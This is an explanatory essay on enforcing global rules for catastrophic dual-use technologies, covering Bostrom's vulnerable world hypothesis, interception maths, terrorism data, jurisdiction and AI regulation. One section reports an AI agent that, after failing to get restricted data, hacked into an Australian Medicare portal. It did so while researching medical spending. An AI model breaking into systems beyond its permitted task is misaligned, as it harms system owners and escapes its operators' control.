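# Enforcing worldwide rules on technologies that let a few people affect everyone, and the cost in privacy and liberty

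## What changes when a few people can affect the whole world?

A state can normally search, arrest and punish people only on its own territory. That is enough for most crimes, such as burglary, because the harm stays within one country. But a nuclear weapon or an engineered virus, and perhaps a very capable AI system, could let a single government, company or determined person do damage on several continents. Rules against such damage have to hold nearly everywhere, and there is no world police force to enforce them.

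Most of these technologies are dual-use, meaning the same knowledge or equipment can serve harmless or harmful ends. Nuclear chain reactions drive both power stations and bombs. A machine that makes DNA to order helps medical laboratories but could also help someone assemble a pathogen. Banning such technologies outright would lose their benefits, but if they are allowed, inspectors have to tell good uses from bad ones that may look much the same. Dangerous technologies also create what economists call an externality, a harm that falls on people who had no part in the decision, because whoever takes the risk gets the gain while the rest of the world bears most of the possible loss.

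### Why ordinary law can live with violations

No society enforces its laws completely. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974), the economist George Stigler argued that this is because enforcement is expensive. Enough police could identify almost every speeding car, but the money has other uses. Stigler expected spending to rise with the seriousness of an offence, and to approach the cost of full enforcement only for crimes of enormous importance.

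According to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), American police cleared only 47.4 per cent of reported violent crimes and 17.4 per cent of property crimes in 2025, meaning that they closed them by an arrest or, exceptionally, by other means. The murder rate was 4.1 per 100,000 people, level with the lowest since the bureau's estimates began in 1936. That still amounts to some 14,000 deaths, yet few people would conclude that the law against murder has failed.

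Deterrence is part of the explanation. In Stigler's account, an offender weighs the expected punishment, which is roughly the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it, so a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction counts about as much as a sure loss of $100. The police can miss nine offenders in ten and still discourage the offence if the penalty is steep and offenders care about it. Each offence that still happens hurts a limited number of people.

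If a single offence can kill millions, punishment afterwards cannot undo the loss, and an attacker who expects to die in the attempt has no reason to fear it. Enforcers would have to prevent nearly every attempt. Stigler's own reasoning suggests very heavy spending in such a case. But money is not the only concern, since Stigler also observed that an agency could easily catch most of the guilty if nobody limited how many innocent people it charged and convicted.

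### Known actors and hidden ones

The phrase "a few actors" covers two different problems. In some cases, everybody knows who the actors are. Nine states have nuclear weapons, a small number of companies develop the most capable AI models, and only a few firms make the advanced chips those models need. These actors are hard to compel, because a nuclear power can resist outside pressure and a leading company may be backed by a government that wants it to stay in the lead. In other cases, the actors are unknown individuals among some eight billion people. Any police officer could arrest such a person, but it is hard to identify them in time.

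The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), describes two separate gaps in government. States cannot reliably stop a determined individual within their borders, and they cannot reliably make each other cooperate when vital interests are at stake. A remedy for one gap can be useless for the other. Cameras on every street do not restrain the government that owns them, and an arms treaty between governments does not help find a dangerous individual. Bostrom suspects that stronger social control may even have made conflict between states worse in the past, since the bloodiest wars depended on governments with a firm grip on taxation, conscription and propaganda.

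The line between known and hidden actors also shifts. States consist of people, and Bostrom cites evidence that for part of the Cold War the United States delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons several levels down the chain of command. During the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. Technologies also get easier to use. Bostrom imagines a dangerous biological technique that at first only specialists in one type of laboratory can carry out, so screening staff more closely significantly reduces the risk. Some years later an average person can do it, and rules written for a short list of laboratories no longer cover most of the people who could use the technique.

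### The "easy nukes" thought experiment

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later learned that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a metal object, some glass and a battery had been enough to make one.

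In the story, Szilard cannot persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. Suppose he reaches President Roosevelt, who somehow manages to ban nuclear physics. The expelled students and professors speculate about the reason, and some guess right. Scientists abroad make the same discovery independently. After the first cities burn, governments try to confiscate the ingredients, but glass is everywhere and people hide their batteries. Governments turn to police raids, paid informers and on-the-spot executions, but people still flee the cities. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

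The story doesn't require a large conspiracy, because given enough people, somebody will act out of hatred, greed, delusion or curiosity. The real world was spared because one material was scarce. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculated that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices, so expensive energy was never the barrier. An easy way of making plutonium would remove the protection. Controls on AI chips are based on a similar hope that one necessary ingredient stays scarce.

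### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, humanity will eventually acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that percentage of humanity.

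The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

1. Limited preventive policing. States lack the surveillance and the means of interception to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit illegal acts, even acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose.
2. Limited global governance. No reliable mechanism exists for solving worldwide coordination problems, above all where states see vital security interests at stake.
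3. Diverse motives. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above states. Bostrom's term also covers states' incomplete control over individuals. For example, people still commit murder even though states forbid it.

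He then sorts the possible vulnerabilities into types.

- In Type-1, destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will very probably bring it about, as with easy nukes.
- In Type-2a, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so, as nuclear rivals would if whichever side struck first could expect to survive.
- In Type-2b, a great many actors each gain from a slightly damaging act and the damage adds up, as it would if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is.
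- In Type-0, a technology carries a hidden danger and its users cause the disaster by accident, as if a physics experiment set off a process that consumed the planet.

The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still count as a Type-1 vulnerability. Bostrom considers a bomb of a few kilotonnes that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build, and judges that most cities would probably escape. If the same team could instead spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he expects civilization to fall within a few years. The pathogen is no easier to make than the bomb, but only one team anywhere has to succeed.

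In a Type-2b vulnerability, a small personal gain can lead enough people to act that their combined actions destroy civilization. Suppose almost everyone could privately do something that saved them a fraction of their annual income, but civilization would collapse if half of humanity did it. Bostrom thinks it plausible that a saving of less than 1 per cent would tempt half the world. If people became altruistic enough that it took 2 per cent to tempt them, the change would prevent collapse only if the saving fell between the old threshold and the new one.

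The typology's categories of accident and rivalry can overlap. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the scientists working on the atomic bomb, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations correctly ruled it out. In 1954 other calculations put the yield of the Castle Bravo test at 6 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15 megatons because the scientists had overlooked the contribution of one lithium isotope. Bostrom asks what the wartime leaders would have done if the calculated chance of igniting the atmosphere had been 1 per cent. They might have gone ahead for fear of a German bomb, and the resulting disaster would then belong largely to Type-2a. He sees the same pattern in a race to build superintelligent AI, where a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

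Bostrom regards the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He also does not claim that stronger surveillance and global governance would be desirable on balance. Nielsen doubts that anyone could test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology that people might ever invent, along with the defences around it. Fire, for example, is much easier to live with where there are fire-retardant materials and firefighters. Nielsen calls the rough opposite the Friendly World Hypothesis and says that people's actual opinions fall on a range between the two.

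The fact that nature has not produced an easy route to catastrophe by chance does not show that none exists. Nielsen argues that chance explores only a tiny part of what is possible, whereas people who understand physics or biology can search deliberately. His argument gives no positive reason to think that a black ball exists, but the enforcement problem does not depend on one, because nuclear weapons are already here and a pandemic can kill millions without ending civilization.

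### Four tasks of enforcement

Enforcing a worldwide rule requires three things in every country. The government must agree to the rule, someone must detect violations, and someone must compel violators to comply. Success at one of these tasks does not ensure success at the others.

Agreement can fail even when everyone sees the danger. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war might annihilate them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom adds that negotiation is slow, and by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. In the scenario where climate change is worse, a state might control its own emissions perfectly and still suffer from its neighbours' emissions.

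A forbidden act is harder to detect when it is quick, hidden or similar to something lawful. Emissions build up over years, so governments can penalise polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. They can't do the same with a bomb made at a kitchen table. Stopping it takes what Bostrom calls preventive policing, which uses surveillance and interception to halt forbidden acts before they happen. In his most extreme scenario, everyone wears a camera and microphone around their neck.

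Nuclear powers are very hard to compel, even though compelling a lone suspect is straightforward. Bostrom writes that effective global governance would make a dangerous first-strike race "trivial" to solve, by prohibiting the weapons and sending inspectors. That is true only because "effective global governance" assumes an institution able to overrule the strongest states, and no such institution exists.

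Bostrom considers a biological weapon that could kill billions after one malicious use, and concludes that even a single state without adequate controls would be unacceptable. He includes a state that refuses controls because its constitution protects privacy, and compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates. A worldwide rule on such a technology would therefore also govern how other countries treat their own citizens.

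### Privacy, liberty and security

Philosophers and lawyers have no single definition of privacy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* entry. Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis wrote in 1890 of a "right to be let alone", and their article also provided a basis for the idea of control over information about oneself. The encyclopedia's *Privacy and Information Technology* entry distinguishes this informational privacy from decisional privacy, the freedom to make intimate choices without interference. Surveillance threatens informational privacy most directly, but the two are connected. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in 1983 that people who cannot tell who knows what about them may lose the freedom to make their own plans.

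The kind of liberty that matters most for enforcement is what philosophers call negative liberty, the absence of obstacles or constraints, usually ones that other people impose. Human-rights lawyers often mean something narrower. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 35* defines "liberty of person" as freedom from confinement of the body, and expressly not as a general freedom of action. A travel ban or a licensing rule can therefore reduce negative liberty without imprisoning anyone.

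The UN Human Rights Committee defines security of person as freedom from injury to the body and the mind. It differs from national security, the safety of a state, which governments often invoke when they refuse inspections. Security of person can be used to argue both for and against enforcement, since a terrorist who spreads a plague and a police officer who beats someone both violate it.

Republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit hold that a slave with a kindly master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at will. Defenders of negative liberty reply that such power reduces freedom by making interference more probable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003). They would therefore judge a monitoring system that officials have never abused by how likely abuse is, while republicans would judge it by whether anyone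 could stop the abuse.

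## How reliable would prevention have to be?

To prevent attacks that could kill millions, the authorities would have to stop nearly every attempt, which could mean 90 per cent of them or 99.9999 per cent. The required rate depends mostly on how many people try each year and how many of them would fail without interference. Nobody knows either number well, but the rate implied by any pair of guesses is simple to calculate.

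### The interception calculation

Suppose that N people or groups attempt a catastrophic attack each year, that the authorities intercept each attempt with probability r, and that every attempt they miss succeeds. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of a year without disaster is r^N.

If there are 100 attempts a year, intercepting 99 per cent of them leaves a 63 per cent chance of disaster that year. Intercepting 99.9 per cent leaves a chance of almost one in ten. Getting the annual risk below 1 per cent takes an interception rate of about 99.99 per cent, so no more than about one attempt in 10,000 can get past enforcement, a far smaller share than drug and tax authorities miss.

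A 1 per cent annual risk of disaster, if it continues for a century, adds up to a 63 per cent chance of at least one. If there were 10,000 attempts over the century, the authorities could miss no more than about one in a million to hold the risk for the whole century to 1 per cent. A system that sensitive would also flag many innocent people.

A hundred attempts a year is only an illustration, but it fits one of Bostrom's guesses. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the "apocalyptic residual" of people willing to destroy civilization. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. If each of them made one attempt in an eighty-year life, there would be about 100 attempts a year. Bostrom does not base his guess on a count of such people.

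In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician John Sotos (2017) tried to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations. He counts the people able to end civilization instead of those willing to. In his model, each of these E people has the same annual chance P of ending civilization, on purpose or by accident, so it survives for y years with probability (1 − P)^(Ey). The median survival time is then roughly 0.7/(EP) years.

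To estimate how many people might one day have the skills, Sotos searched a database of biomedical papers for work on genetic techniques, and found almost 180,000 people who had published five or more articles in eight years. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the same equation and calculates that if each of them had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a civilization-ending plague, the median lifespan of civilization would be 3.8 years. Under those assumptions, there would be one attempt every five or six years, so bringing the annual risk down to 1 per cent would require intercepting about 94 per cent of attempts, which is far easier than intercepting 99.99 per cent.

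Sotos put the number of people who could do this today at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, rather than 180,000. He counts only those who can both make a weapon and deliver it. But he also imagines hospitals that employ a million people to engineer viruses for individual patients. To keep the risk at 1 per cent over ten years, each employee's annual chance of causing a disaster would have to be below one in a billion, which he suspects is impossible given human nature.

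The average risk per person can also mislead, because one person may account for most of the total. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* describes a case with 2,755 people and families rich enough to spend a billion dollars on such a plague. If each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating it, civilization's median lifespan is 251 years. If just one of them instead has a 15 per cent annual chance, the median drops to 4.2 years.

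### When most attempts fail by themselves

Real attackers often bungle their attempts, but the calculation so far has treated every attempt the authorities miss as a success. If a missed attempt succeeds with probability s, each attempt causes a disaster with probability s(1 − r), and the chance of a safe year becomes (1 − s(1 − r))^N. The table shows roughly what share of attempts the authorities must intercept to keep the annual risk at 1 per cent.

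| Attempts per year | Every missed attempt succeeds | 1 in 10 succeeds | 1 in 100 succeeds | 1 in 1,000 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | none |
| 100 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

Technical difficulty therefore reduces the share of attempts that the police have to stop. If only one missed attempt in a thousand succeeds, the authorities can miss one attempt in ten and still meet the target. But s, the share of missed attempts that succeed, can rise even if the number of attackers and the quality of policing stay the same.

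Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that attempts tend to fail because skill and murderous intent rarely occur together. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. One exception was Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Amodei fears that AI could guide an unskilled person through the work step by step. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. If that likelihood triples, the authorities have to cut the share of attempts they fail to stop to a third of what it was to keep the risk the same.

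Amodei also thinks the best objection to his own view is that violent people may not choose biological weapons even if they could make them. The attacker might get infected, the disease would be hard to aim at particular victims, and the work could take months, which requires patience that most disturbed loners lack. He would bet against an attack happening immediately once one becomes widely possible. But he thinks it unwise to rely on this, because organised terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers are patient and even an extremely rare motive "only has to materialize once".

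### The limits of deterrence

The threat of punishment can deter an extortionist, who wants to live to spend the ransom, but not someone who is content to die in the attack. Bostrom concludes that deterrence would be inadequate for sufficiently destructive technologies even if every perpetrator were certain to be caught.

The prospect of failure may still discourage people who do not fear punishment. An attacker who is ready to die usually wants the attack to work, and might give up or choose an easier target if the police seem likely to stop it. Better interception could therefore lower N as well as raise r, though probably not to zero.

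Punishment also does little to restrain people who think they are doing good. Bostrom describes the unilateralist's curse, in which many well-meaning people each decide separately whether to do something risky, such as publishing a weapon design. Their judgments differ, and the design is published if even one of them wrongly thinks that is wise. As the number of people grows, the chance that somebody publishes approaches certainty.

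### Halving the number of willing attackers

A government could instead try to reduce the number of people who want to destroy civilization, a group Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual". He estimates that halving this group would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities, where destruction becomes easy, by only 5 or 10 per cent.

His reason is that nobody knows in advance how destructive a new technology will be. If an invention makes it easy for an average person to kill at least a million people, he treats it as about equally likely that the most one person could kill is one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. His threshold for devastation, 15 per cent of humanity, is about 1.2 billion deaths. Reaching it would take 1,200 attackers who each killed a million, 120 who killed ten million, 12 who killed a hundred million, two who killed a billion, or one who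 killed everyone. Reducing the number of willing attackers from 100 to 50 would not change whether the threshold is reached in any of these cases, and reducing it from 200 to 100 would change the outcome only if each attacker killed ten million.

Suppose the number of attackers needed could lie anywhere within k orders of magnitude (factors of ten), with each order of magnitude equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers lowers that number by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30 orders of magnitude, so the probability that there are enough attackers falls by about 0.30/k. This is 10 percentage points if k is 3 and 5 points if k is 6. A fall of 10 points from near certainty removes about a tenth of the risk, as in Bostrom's estimate, but a fall from 50 to 40 per cent removes a fifth.

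The argument also depends on every willing attacker acting and succeeding. The number of attempts matters much more when the authorities already intercept nearly all of them. If they intercept 99.99 per cent, reducing attempts from 100 a year to 50 cuts the annual risk of disaster from about 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If they intercept only 90 per cent, disaster is almost certain either way. These figures support Bostrom's own view that changing people's preferences is a useful adjunct to other measures.

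### Who has tried, and how often they failed

Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, wrote that researchers on existential risk had hardly discussed who would want to destroy the world. The most relevant case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group whose leader, Asahara Shoko, came to believe that the group had to bring about the apocalypse and that he would emerge as a new Christ. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, recount that the group ran for parliament, lost, and turned to violence. It sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and even a device to cause earthquakes. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

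Aum had the motive that worries Bostrom, and nobody intercepted its subway attack. Civilization was safe because the group could not make anything nearly destructive enough to threaten it. In the calculation, r was zero that day and s was tiny. Kallenborn and Ackerman find that other groups that wanted to harm all of humanity also had ambitions far beyond their capability.

Broader figures come from a database at START, a terrorism research consortium based at the University of Maryland. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) reports 593 plots and other events between 1990 and 2024 in which non-state actors, mostly with ideological motives, used or pursued chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, about eight a year. At least 65 attacks killed someone, and the known deaths total 546. Only 28 attacks involved a biological agent,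 and all of those since 2011 used toxins, which do not spread from person to person. The perpetrators generally lacked significant chemical or biological skills.

Eight a year greatly overstates the number of attempts to destroy civilization. At least 43 per cent of the attacks took place around active insurgencies, where the fighters were generally trying to win a local war, and anti-abortion activists carried out another 22. The database also does not show the interception rate. More than half of the events never became attacks, but these include plots that the planners abandoned as well as plots that the police stopped, and START can only count plots that became public.

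Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people would want to exterminate humanity. But an individual acting alone would find it much harder than a group, and the members of a group usually need to share an ideology. Few ideologies call for the end of the world. The candidates they describe are:

- Beliefs that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can replace it, as in Aum.
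- Extreme environmentalism. A group called RISE wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries.
- A strong form of negative utilitarianism, the view that morality is about minimising suffering, which could imply ending all human life. They know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted it.

They conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause harm on this scale in the near to medium term, though new technology could make it considerably easier. They also warn that failed attempts are a biased sample, because nobody would be left to study a successful one.

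Would-be attackers also want different things. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) distinguishes four goals: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, setting off an apocalyptic war and causing human extinction. A government may be able to bargain with a group that threatens mass killing to gain territory or money, but it has nothing to offer someone whose final goal is extinction. Motives can also change, as when Aum moved from elections to violence.

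### Attempts come in clusters

The r^N formula treats attempts as independent, but the START data contain surges that come largely from single organisations. Binder attributes the early 1990s peak to Aum, the 2007 peak to al-Qaeda in Iraq, and the 2014 to 2017 peak to its successor, Islamic State.

Prevention can be easier when attempts are clustered. If all 100 attempts in a year come from one organisation, and the police either break it up in time or miss it entirely, they only have to succeed once. If they have a 99 per cent chance of doing so, the annual risk of an attack is 1 per cent. But if they miss the organisation, all 100 attempts get through. Attacks may also inspire imitators. Bostrom expects that after one attack with an easily made nuclear weapon, people everywhere would be aware of the option, so the number of attempts could jump when the authorities were least ready.

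The number of willing attackers may depend on the methods used to stop them. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a comment on Bostrom's paper, Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom pays little attention to who belongs to the apocalyptic residual. He argues that its membership is not fixed and that researchers should study which experiences lead people into it. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of its members. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death.

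Ćirković relies more on the novel than on actual cases, and the best-documented cases fit his account poorly, since Aum and Kaczynski both came from democracies. But his proposal to study and deradicalise such people does not depend on totalitarianism being the main cause. He also warns of a vicious circle in which expanding surveillance creates more of the people it is meant to catch. If a surveillance programme doubled the number of attempts, it would have to more than halve the share of attempts that get through to reduce the risk.

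## Why is it so hard to enforce one rule in every country?

A state's power to compel, search or punish people, which lawyers call its jurisdiction to enforce, normally ends at its border. Its power to make laws extends further. France can make it a crime for a French citizen to do something in Brazil, but French police cannot arrest that person there without Brazil's consent.

The Permanent Court of International Justice drew this distinction in the *Lotus* case of 1927. A French steamer had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish people. When the steamer reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. The judges held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission, but that it has wide freedom to apply its own laws to events elsewhere. Turkey therefore had the right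 to try the officer, but it could arrest him only because he had come into port.

A treaty can give states permission to enforce a rule in each other's territory, but under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined, then announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The UN Security Council can impose obligations on every member of the United Nations, but China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto its decisions, so the Council cannot coerce any of those five.

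### Italy's fine against Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, gathered pictures of faces from the internet and sold the resulting database to law enforcement. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, decided that this violated the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It fined Clearview €20 million and ordered it to delete the data it had collected in Italy. More than two years later, the Garante had not collected the fine and Clearview had not deleted the data, according to a 2025 report by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

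Guido Scorza, one of the Garante's commissioners, said that Clearview never responded to the Garante's notices. He blamed the lack of any international convention that would give an Italian decision effect against an American company. The Garante could interpret the law, investigate and set a penalty, but it had no way to make a company in the United States pay.

The Garante had slightly more success with DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot stores its data in China. When DeepSeek said that the GDPR did not apply to it, the Garante blocked the chatbot in Italy. Italy needed nobody's permission because the block takes effect on Italian territory. Scorza said the agency could do little more.

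Fines also go unpaid for reasons other than borders. IAPP cites an *Irish Independent* finding that Ireland's regulator had collected only a small fraction of the fines it imposed over five years. Companies often challenge such decisions, which can delay payment for a long time. But a company that fights a fine in an Irish court at least accepts that the court can settle the matter, whereas Clearview ignored the Garante.

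### What could Australia do about the Medicare breach?

In June 2026 an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, broke into an Australian government website. The American company OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health-statistics agency. It then hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

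OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email the next day, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent it. The company wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed personal information or patients' records. It later said it had wanted to finish its investigation first, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

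Australia had laws that might have applied. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, a guide to incidents of this kind by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, cites Criminal Code offences of causing unauthorised access to restricted data or unauthorised changes to it. Prosecutors must prove that a person intended the access or the change, which is difficult if a model acted outside its instructions. The evidence is also likely to be abroad, and Australian police cannot search a company's offices in California or seize its records there without American help.

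Privacy law was also of little help. According to the law firm Constangy's guide, *Australian Privacy Act & the Australian Privacy Principles*, the Privacy Act covers larger foreign companies that "carry on business" in Australia. But its security rule applies to whoever holds the personal information, which in this case was Services Australia. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said there was a clear indication that the agent had not obtained anyone's personal details.

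In September, Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). By November, the *Guardian* was reporting that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties, according to *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). When journalists asked Albanese whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

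Australia's options were to repair the portal, demand explanations and write stricter laws for future cases. OpenAI published an apology, and its chief strategy officer apologised to a parliamentary inquiry. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 and to create an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. The government is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that did not take reasonable steps to stop harm caused by their models.

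Such an offence would largely remove the need to prove that the breach was intentional, but it would not give Australian officials any power in California. Whether OpenAI paid a fine would depend on its assets in Australia, American cooperation, or how much it wanted to keep doing business in Australia. Its desire to do business there gives Australia some influence. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reported that the breach had increased scrutiny of approvals for data centres, which AI companies need and which only Australian authorities can grant in Australia.

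### Using access to a market

A state can influence a foreign company by requiring it to follow local rules in order to do business with residents. The EU is the best-known example. After the GDPR took effect, many companies rebuilt their data systems to meet European standards and then used the same systems everywhere, because running a separate, weaker version elsewhere would have cost more. Legal scholars call this spread of European rules the Brussels effect.

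The tendency of EU rules to spread to other countries may be weaker for AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposing arguments. The first is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, giving Europeans a full risk assessment and other customers much less. The second is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, and making a separate model for each market is expensive. These arguments concern different kinds of rule. A duty to disclose something can easily remain European, while a duty to train a model differently is more likely to affect users everywhere.

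Few states have a market large enough to let them enforce their digital rules abroad effectively. *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, by Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, calls those that can "regulatory oligarchs". Jamin Tan, an official at Singapore's media regulator, told the IAPP meeting that a small nation does not "have the privilege of dictating" to global companies. Hacker and colleagues suggest that smaller states regulate the businesses they can reach, which are the local ones that adapt and use AI models. To influence the developers, these states could form coalitions in the bodies that set technical standards, where each country's delegation usually has one vote. The EU's AI Act presumes that a company following recognised standards complies with the Act, so a vote on a standard can affect what American and Chinese companies must do to sell in Europe.

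Threatening to cut off market access does not work against a company that does not need the market, as Clearview apparently did not need Italy's. A company can also leave, at least for a while, as OpenAI did when it cut off access to ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 during a dispute with the Garante. Blocking an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, does not affect copies that people already have. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was not a product on sale in Australia, so a rule that applied only to products sold there would not have covered it. The Australian government would have had to threaten OpenAI's other business. A foreign army that builds AI for its own use may have no such business to threaten.

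### What national AI laws allow regulators to do

Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no developer of the most advanced AI models but still matter as markets or regulators. They looked for provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain practices and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of these. But only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on what they found.

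The prohibitions were also almost four times as likely to cover what people do with an AI system as what the system is capable of. Schwab and colleagues point out that enforcement therefore has to wait for harm, which is a serious weakness if the harm is a pandemic. Outside the EU, none of the twenty had imposed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

The EU's AI Act does impose such duties, and allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on developers of general-purpose models. A central EU AI Office is responsible for enforcing these provisions. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose criticisms Schwab and colleagues set out to examine, doubts that this will achieve much. He argues that the EU has repeatedly delayed implementing the Act and that political support for enforcing it against leading developers is fragile.

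In the United States, where several of those developers are based, the main laws come from individual states. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises two of them. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine can't exceed 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that a similar Illinois law will be the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

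These laws are easier to enforce than Australia's because American courts can order an American company to hand over documents and pay. But the laws were not written to protect foreign governments. OpenAI waited four weeks after documenting the Medicare breach before telling anyone in Australia. Both states set shorter deadlines for reporting, but only for incidents that count as critical, and the reports go to state officials.

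### Havens and the weakest link

Strict rules in one country give some companies a reason to move to a haven, a place whose weak rules or weak enforcement attract activity restricted elsewhere. Choosing a location for that reason is called regulatory arbitrage. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* compares it to merchants avoiding a king's tax by docking a few miles further along the coast. The article warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might also relocate, which would make avoiding safety rules a competitive advantage.

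In *Offshore*, Nussbaum (2023) imagines a company that wants to flood a neighbouring country's election with false stories. A holding company in Bermuda licenses an algorithm from Ireland, buys training data from a country with few privacy rules, rents a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to Guernsey. Each step might be legal where it happens, and no single government sees all of them. Offshore finance already works this way, as does shipping, where owners register vessels in Panama or Liberia under "flags of convenience" to escape stricter rules on safety, tax and working conditions. Nussbaum argues that if owners can do this with huge ships that anyone can track, software will be even harder to control.

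Neither article gives an example of an AI company that has moved to escape a safety rule. The comparison with shipping is also imperfect, because changing a ship's flag takes some paperwork, while a data centre for training the most advanced models costs billions of dollars and needs a lot of electricity. Nussbaum accepts that the best systems belonged to large companies with much to lose. Havens are a more immediate problem for smaller models that can run on rented computers, and these models become more numerous as AI gets cheaper.

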